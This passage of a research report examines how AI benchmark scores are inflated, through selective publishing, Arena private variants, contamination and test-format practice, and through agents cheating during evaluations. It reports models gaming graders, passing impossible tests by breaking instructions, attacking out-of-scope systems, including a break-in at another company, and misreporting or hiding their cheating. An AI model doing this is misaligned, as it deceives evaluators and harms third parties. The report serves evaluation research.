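A stronger reward for accuracy eliminates work on reliability in the first case but increases it in the third. The third case might apply if the same skill improves both accuracy and reliability. For example, a model that learns to check its own working may make fewer mistakes and also become better at recognising doubtful answers.

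Holmström and Milgrom (1991) concluded that when tasks compete for a worker's effort and the employer can't measure one of them, weak incentives for the measurable task, or even a fixed wage, may work best. A fixed wage isn't an option for AI developers, but benchmark designers can choose what to reward. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) adapts Holmström and Milgrom's model to this choice. A designer gives each question a weight, and a laboratory directs its effort according to the weights. The best weights depend on how much society values each improvement, how hard it is to achieve, and how noisy the question is, but they can't reward a quality that no question measures.

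In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system that optimises a proxy containing only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so at the limit, more of one means less of another. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could still take resources from it to improve its proxy score.

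Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, none of which can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources until all four equal 5, the total rises to 20, but the proxy is still below its maximum. Pushing the proxy further, to its maximum, gives about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is less than at the start.

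In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimising a proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss if the attributes it leaves out can fall far enough. Resource limits must also prevent gains in some attributes from making up for unlimited losses in others, and optimisation must continue to the end. Neither of these last two conditions clearly holds for AI developers, because they stop training at some point and their computing power and data have grown, so several qualities can improve at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by updating the proxy as the system changes, much as evaluators do when they replace old benchmarks.

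The training experiments suggest that abstention and calibration suffer more because the reward ignores them than because of an unavoidable trade-off with accuracy. Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward did poorly on both, as the fifth premise predicts. But when Shi and colleagues rewarded justified abstention, and Damani and colleagues rewarded accurate confidence, they repaired much of the damage with a modest loss of accuracy.

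### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can make its published scores look better without changing the model. If it runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the best five, the published average will be higher than the full average, partly through luck.

Outsiders can rarely tell why a score is missing. The reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no results for MMLU or MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The developers probably left them out because the best models all score so high on these tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. But developers may also leave out scores because of cost or because the results don't suit their marketing.

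The scores that developers give for competing models can be misleading too. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published alongside new models in a single week. The tables mixed the developers' own tests with figures copied from rivals' announcements and public leaderboards. A company might therefore test its new model with the newest harness and the highest reasoning setting, then compare the result with a rival's older score from less favourable conditions.

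Anthropic reported AutomationBench scores of 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same models. Marie attributes such differences to the version of the benchmark, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring. They aren't evidence that Meta manipulated its table, since its higher figures were for competitors' models. Claude Opus 5 scored higher in both tables, but its lead was about twice as large in Anthropic's (7.3 points) as in Meta's (3.6 points).

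### Entering many private variants

Arena ranks models by popular vote. Its leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. A statistical model then converts the votes into ratings. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning, ignoring ties, is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 17 points gives a 52% chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

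*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the leaderboard using records of 2 million of these comparisons. It found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the result for the version they preferred. It identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

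Picking the best of several noisy ratings biases the result upward, even if the variants are identical. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can discard the lower rating still benefits from the noise.

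The size of the benefit is more open to dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replies that the result depends on how much the simulated ratings vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. If ratings are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points would require a standard deviation of about 65. The margins of error for the two identical copies, roughly 20 points either way, imply a standard deviation of about 10. With that standard deviation, the best of 27 identical variants would be overrated by about 20 points.

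Arena itself estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena planned to label the model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a real preference among voters that is unrelated to accuracy. Arena argues that any sizeable lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This is reasonable if "best" means most popular with Arena's voters, but an insurer may care more about accuracy.

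Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain by training on Arena's data. They increased the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data did little for other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't measure how much the model's rating on the live leaderboard would rise. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general, and Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it would hold for a model trained to do well on ArenaHard.

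Neither side is disinterested. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard that Arena runs.

### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, shortly after testing the 27 private variants. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced on his blog, gave an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version was not the one people could download.

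Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name and that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions.

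When Arena added the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from earlier generations. A user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. The different style of the answers more plausibly explains the gap than luck in the voting. Anyone who had chosen Llama 4 for its rating of 1417 would have got a different version from the one that received that rating.

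Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. If so, no single model had achieved all the scores Meta published. LeCun was a senior insider, but he may not have witnessed this himself. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

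### Practising the format of the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied a less objectionable way to raise scores, which they call training on the test task. A developer prepares the model for the kind of question on the test without using the test's own questions. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners' altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

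They tested 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage in accuracy at equal computing power. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

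The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved a lot, newer ones much less, and the gap between them nearly disappeared on both benchmarks. This suggests that the newer models had been ahead because they had already been trained on similar material.

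Changing the question format gave a similar result. Developers usually test models on ARC (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag without listing the options. Instead, the evaluator checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

| Test and format | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, options listed | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
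| GSM8K, free response | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, options not listed | 0.1 | Not reported |
| ARC, options listed | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, options not listed | 1.2 | Not reported |
| HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 | 0.9 |

If the newer models had memorised the answers to ARC, they should have had an advantage whether or not the options were listed. They had one only when the options were listed, so it is more likely that they were better at answering multiple-choice questions. When the researchers stopped listing the options in MMLU, the newer models' advantage also fell to less than one point. MMLU scores had therefore partly reflected skill at multiple choice, which does little to help an insurer's customers.

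The GSM8K result is less damaging to the benchmark, because a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems has probably become better at mathematics, not just at taking a mathematics test. But comparisons are still misleading when models have had different amounts of practice. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the older Llama 2 and Pythia families. Afterwards, all three families did about equally well for the computing power used to train them. A company choosing a base model to train further for its own purposes could easily have picked the wrong one. The study is weaker evidence about finished products, because their users benefit from whatever practice the developer has provided, though the researchers found similar patterns in 36 instruction and chat models.

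Some tests also allow shortcuts that a model could learn through practice. In multiple-choice tests, for example, the wrong options are often artificial, so the right one may stand out. shash42 describes a simple program that got at least half the questions right on MMMU-Pro by looking only at the options, although the test is supposed to require understanding images.

### Contamination and GSM1k

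Contamination can be unintentional, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, including pages that reproduce benchmark questions. The usual safeguard is to remove training text that shares long strings of words with a benchmark, but this misses paraphrases. Some developers check more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark tasks for both matching text and similar meaning.

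In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created a new version of GSM8K to measure how much contamination had inflated scores. Their employer, Scale AI, had people write the problems without help from language models, then had other people solve each one independently. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. They kept the final set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, private.

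The old and new problem sets were comparable in two tests with people. In the first, 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In the second, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems were no harder.

The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8%. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, as did many obscure models near the top of a public leaderboard. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (r² = 0.36), which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both sets.

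This is good evidence that the best models had not merely memorised answers. A model with 90% accuracy on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so a large inflation would have been visible. Even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, but it still got more than half of GSM1k right.

The researchers offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

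However, GSM1k can't be used to detect training on the test task. Its problems resemble those in GSM8K as closely as possible, so a model that has practised this type of problem will do well on both. The finding that leading models memorised little of GSM8K is therefore consistent with the finding that practice explained a 19-point gap between older and newer models on it.

### What researchers have found since

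More recent evidence of contamination is stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported overfitting in recent model releases and signs that some agents recalled hidden tests. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. The software benchmark SWE-bench has also had contamination problems.

A model that reproduces a question and its answer has almost certainly seen them, but this alone doesn't show how much its score rose as a result. The finding about base models also doesn't overturn the GSM1k result for the leading models of 2024, which were mostly closed commercial products. That finding matters most to researchers who use public base models to test new training methods. If a score rises after training, they may not know whether the method taught the model something or helped it recall an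 answer it had already seen.

Combining many tests makes a leaderboard harder, but not impossible, to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats the task sets in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates, so training on a task set is like bribing a voter. In the worst case, no efficient method can find the fewest task sets a developer must train on to win. This gives limited protection in practice, because the same study calculated exactly how many task sets that would take for a given leaderboard.

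Keeping the questions secret doesn't seem to help a benchmark tell the best models apart for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that those curated by experts did so for longer, but whether the test data were public made no clear difference. If leaked answers were the main reason for rising scores, public benchmarks should have stopped working sooner. The result fits better with real improvement, or with training models on the same type of task, which developers can do without seeing the hidden questions.

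## Models that exploit the grader

Developers can tune a model for a benchmark before the test starts, but an agent can also raise its own score during the test, even if its training data has been cleaned. It can do this because it has tools, and its environment usually includes a grading program and sometimes a way to reach the answers.

In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter treats the two problems separately but thinks one makes the other worse. A system that optimises a reward will use a loophole as readily as a useful solution, and companies that use benchmarks as marketing have little reason to look for loopholes.

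### What counts as cheating

Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into two categories. In solution contamination, the model gets information during the test that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, the model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to get credit for work that doesn't accomplish the intended task.

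The definition doesn't mention intent, and a model that misunderstood a rule damages the score as much as one that knowingly broke it. But applying the definition requires someone to decide what the task measures and what an agent may do, which benchmark designers often leave vague. For instance, programmers routinely look things up, so whether an agent may do so on a programming test is a matter of convention. Hamin and Edelman recommend setting clear rules in the prompt, agreeing on them across laboratories, closing loopholes and reviewing transcripts.

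CAISI built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations. Each figure below is the percentage of all transcripts that show a model succeeding by cheating.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Solution contamination | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cybersecurity challenges | 0.3% | None listed |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploiting known software flaws | None listed | 4.8% |

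These figures are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases. They are also shares of all runs, and would be larger as shares of successful runs. For example, if agents had passed a quarter of their CVE-Bench runs, 4.8% of all runs would be nearly a fifth of the successful ones.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a later study from the security company Dreadnode, found far more cheating. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Kouremetis compares this with CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench, but CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, not of passes. Measured the same way, the cheating rate is 15.4% (41.5 − 26.1), about 50 times CAISI's. Different models, looser restrictions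 or the closer audit could each explain part of the difference. Unless the evaluator has checked for cheating, a buyer can't assume that it inflates a published score by only a fraction of a point.

### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, almost unusable for a leading model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long each of its software tasks would take a person. It then calculates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length refers to the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

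When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same type of harness. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
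| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the suspect runs gives an accurate success rate only if the model, without cheating, would have done as well in those runs as it did in the others, and nobody can check that. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model had been unable to cheat, its success rate would have been somewhere between those figures. Discarding the four runs gives three out of six, or 50%, but the model may have cheated where it was stuck, in which case 50% is too high.

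Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate of 71 hours therefore depends heavily on extrapolating from shorter tasks. The upper end of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

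METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures instead of an independent measurement.

The model's rank might also depend on how the evaluator counts cheating, even though rankings often stay the same when the test questions change. With cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. With cheating counted as success, its estimate was more than 20 times higher.

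Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for a company that wants to know how often the model does what it is asked, because the company doesn't want tasks completed by a forbidden route. But the same rule may underestimate the most a model could do, which is what METR wanted to know, since it was assessing whether the model could automate AI research.

METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The additions ease the shortage of long tasks, but an agent can cheat on those too.

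### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Evaluators normally have to read transcripts to tell an honest pass from a dishonest one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using programming tasks that a model can pass only by breaking the instructions. It adapts 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, which asks for short programs, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve larger bodies of code. Both benchmarks grade a solution by running tests that compare its output with the expected result.

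The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, if the task is to write a function that squares a number, an input of 2 should give 4. In the "one-off" version, the test requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. The researchers instructed agents to follow the written task and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent that follows these instructions should score 0%, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

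The researchers checked the altered SWE-bench tasks by running the original correct solution and an empty solution against the new tests. Both solutions should fail, so the researchers removed the tasks where either passed. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was also more common on altered tasks whose original versions were easy, so models don't cheat only when a problem is too hard for them.

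The one-off figure has a milder interpretation. Programmers often treat a test as the more exact statement of what a customer wants, so a model that follows the test instead of the description may have judged that the description contains the mistake. The instructions ruled that out, but the judgement is not absurd. This defence is weaker for the conflicting version, because the tests contradict each other.

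ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when the only honest response is to report a problem. In that respect it resembles the tests of abstention with unanswerable questions, except that a model that carries on is rewarded with a passing grade instead of a plausible number. An ordinary task has an honest solution, and a model that finds it has no need to cheat, so these rates don't mean that 76% of GPT-5's passes on the ordinary benchmark are invalid.

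Cheating on complex tasks is hard to detect afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read the transcripts, the models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

### The UK institute's analysis

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut. This definition includes failed attempts, whereas CAISI's figures count only successes. AISI adds that the label doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

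All five models in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate is 67 out of 475 runs. If those runs were independent, its 95% interval would be about 11% to 17%, so the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. AISI suggests that training methods matter as well as capability, which would also explain why newer Claude models did better on ImpossibleBench. An AI monitor labelled the runs and may have missed some attempts, so these rates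 are lower bounds too.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models didn't consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the forbidden action either. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, but sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

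AISI says that people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. A score can therefore be sound even if a model often tries to cheat, provided that someone checks the transcripts. An outside evaluator may not have time to do this just before a release.

An attempt to cheat can also do harm outside the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models, while being tested, broke into another company's systems to look for a benchmark's answers.

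### Results for newer models

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better on a test that the company designed after that disclosure. For the test, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a decoy answer in a system that the agent had no permission to attack. With the usual safeguards off and reasoning at its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. A grader that accepted the decoy answer could have ranked Sol far above Astra, even though Astra behaved as intended.

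OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on this test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, and a test by AISI in the same document shows why. AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges. When the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently in a real network.

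To test both models on ordinary work, OpenAI had them redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. It raised milder flags on 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra, and flags for exploiting a reward or grader were among those that were less common with Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's (9.6% of runs against 2.8%). But after OpenAI excluded the runs where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

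*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report with a similar finding, that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These results are encouraging, and they make the rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a poor guide to the models that companies can now buy. But METR had warned in its June evaluation that if later models showed much less misconduct, they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did. The lower rates probably reflect a real improvement, because they appear across several tests, but that improvement is now harder for evaluators to confirm.

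### What cheating says about production

A model that passes a benchmark by cheating has found a gap that the designers missed. That takes skill, though often not the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. The cheating is also evidence that the model may satisfy the letter of a goal at the expense of its purpose. An insurer might judge an AI claims agent by the share of cases it closes. An agent with the same skill and tendency could close cases in ways that leave customers unpaid, and the insurer would still record a high closure rate.

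Reiter points out that professional programmers don't want to get around their own tests, because the tests help them deliver working software. An agent rewarded only for passing the tests has no further incentive to make the software work. The harm is greatest, as AISI notes, where results are hard to verify, because a false pass is least likely to be discovered there.

But a cheating rate from a benchmark doesn't carry over directly to production, because it depends so much on the instructions and the setup.

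| Models and tasks | Change in the instructions or setup | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | Stricter prompt | 92% | 1% |
| o3, conflicting LiveCodeBench | Stricter prompt | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | Stricter prompt | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | Option to stop and flag the task for a person | 54% | 9% |
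| 22 models, cybersecurity tasks | Strict rules and warnings | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated cybersecurity | Limits on internet access made explicit | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The studies count different things, so only the changes within each row are comparable. All six changes reduced cheating, some greatly, but none eliminated it. The option to flag a task reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models. Kouremetis found that four of the 22 models cheated more under stricter prompts, but with only 23 tasks per model and prompt, one or two extra cases could be chance.

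The large effects of wording suggest that some of what evaluators call cheating is a misreading of vague rules. A company can partly fix this by stating its limits and giving the agent an acceptable way to fail, but it can't state every limit. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents that finished the work broke the unstated restriction every time. Limiting agents' access can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the ordinary tasks also dropped because honest agents use tests to check their work.

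Test conditions can also exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in more than half of its runs, but those runs had safeguards off and used tasks that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. On the replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about once in 740 runs. The two figures measure different kinds of conduct, but the first would be far too pessimistic as a forecast for everyday work. Relying on the second might lead a company to underestimate the risk on the rare job that turns out to be impossible. The company could follow ImpossibleBench and include a few impossible jobs in its own trials, to see whether the agent reports them or returns something that passes.

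## Whether benchmark results carry over to real work

A model can pass a test without cheating and still produce work that nobody would use. Researchers have studied this most closely in software. One benchmark, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from real software projects, and AI developers regularly cite it when they announce new coding models.

### How a SWE-bench task works

Users of open-source software report bugs and request changes in public posts called issues. A programmer who resolves an issue submits a set of code edits, called a patch, in a pull request. The project's maintainers review the patch and, if they approve it, merge it into the main code. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 Python projects.

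The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. After the agent edits the code, the grader runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set already passes and should keep passing, which checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

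The tests for the fix come from the original pull request, where programmers wrote them to check one particular patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives examples of tasks where such tests work well and where they don't. In one, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1), and the test checks that the function now handles it. In another, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn asks why a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers chose in a discussion the agent can't read, so an agent that fixed the problem sensibly would almost certainly fail the test.

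OpenAI worked with 93 programmers to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. Each of 1,699 tasks went to three reviewers, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3%. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

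By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% and rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it rejected correct patches. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the issue never mentions, so a working patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't specify. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

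The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests are most likely to turn up. The 82 tasks with flawed tests make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, so the benchmark had little room left to show improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't mention, but the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models for memorisation. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the wording of one task and its complete fix from the task's ID alone, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes in detail. If GPT-5.2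 solved all 31 tasks from memory, memorisation added 6.2 points to its score.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified to estimate how much familiarity helps models. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised version.

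Disguising the code could also make a task harder for a model that had never seen the original, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with issues that appeared after the models' release. The models again needed more steps on the disguised versions, but they solved as many of these as of the undisguised ones. Familiarity with the original code therefore seems to explain most of the drop. Most of the four models were small and inexpensive, and the effect on the leading models of late 2026 may be larger or smaller.

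### SWE-bench Pro and the retraction

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorised answers on SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

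OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark after five months, when a second audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, describes the July 2026 audit. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

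Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass because their tests barely checked the requested feature. The agents named this as the fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The other broken tasks mostly had over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above roughly 75% to 77%. The best score was 80.3%, so at least one model must have passed some of them. Models may remember the fix or guess the hidden requirement, and some requirements may be unreasonable to test but possible to meet.

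### Errors in both directions

Overly strict tests make a model look worse than it is, while weak tests and memorised fixes make it look better. Weak tests are harder to notice than strict ones because people have little reason to investigate a pass.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that SWE-bench passes some incorrect patches partly because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all of each project's tests on patches from three agents, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed. They also compared passing patches with the original fixes and checked a sample of the differences by hand. From both checks, they estimated that weak grading had inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points.

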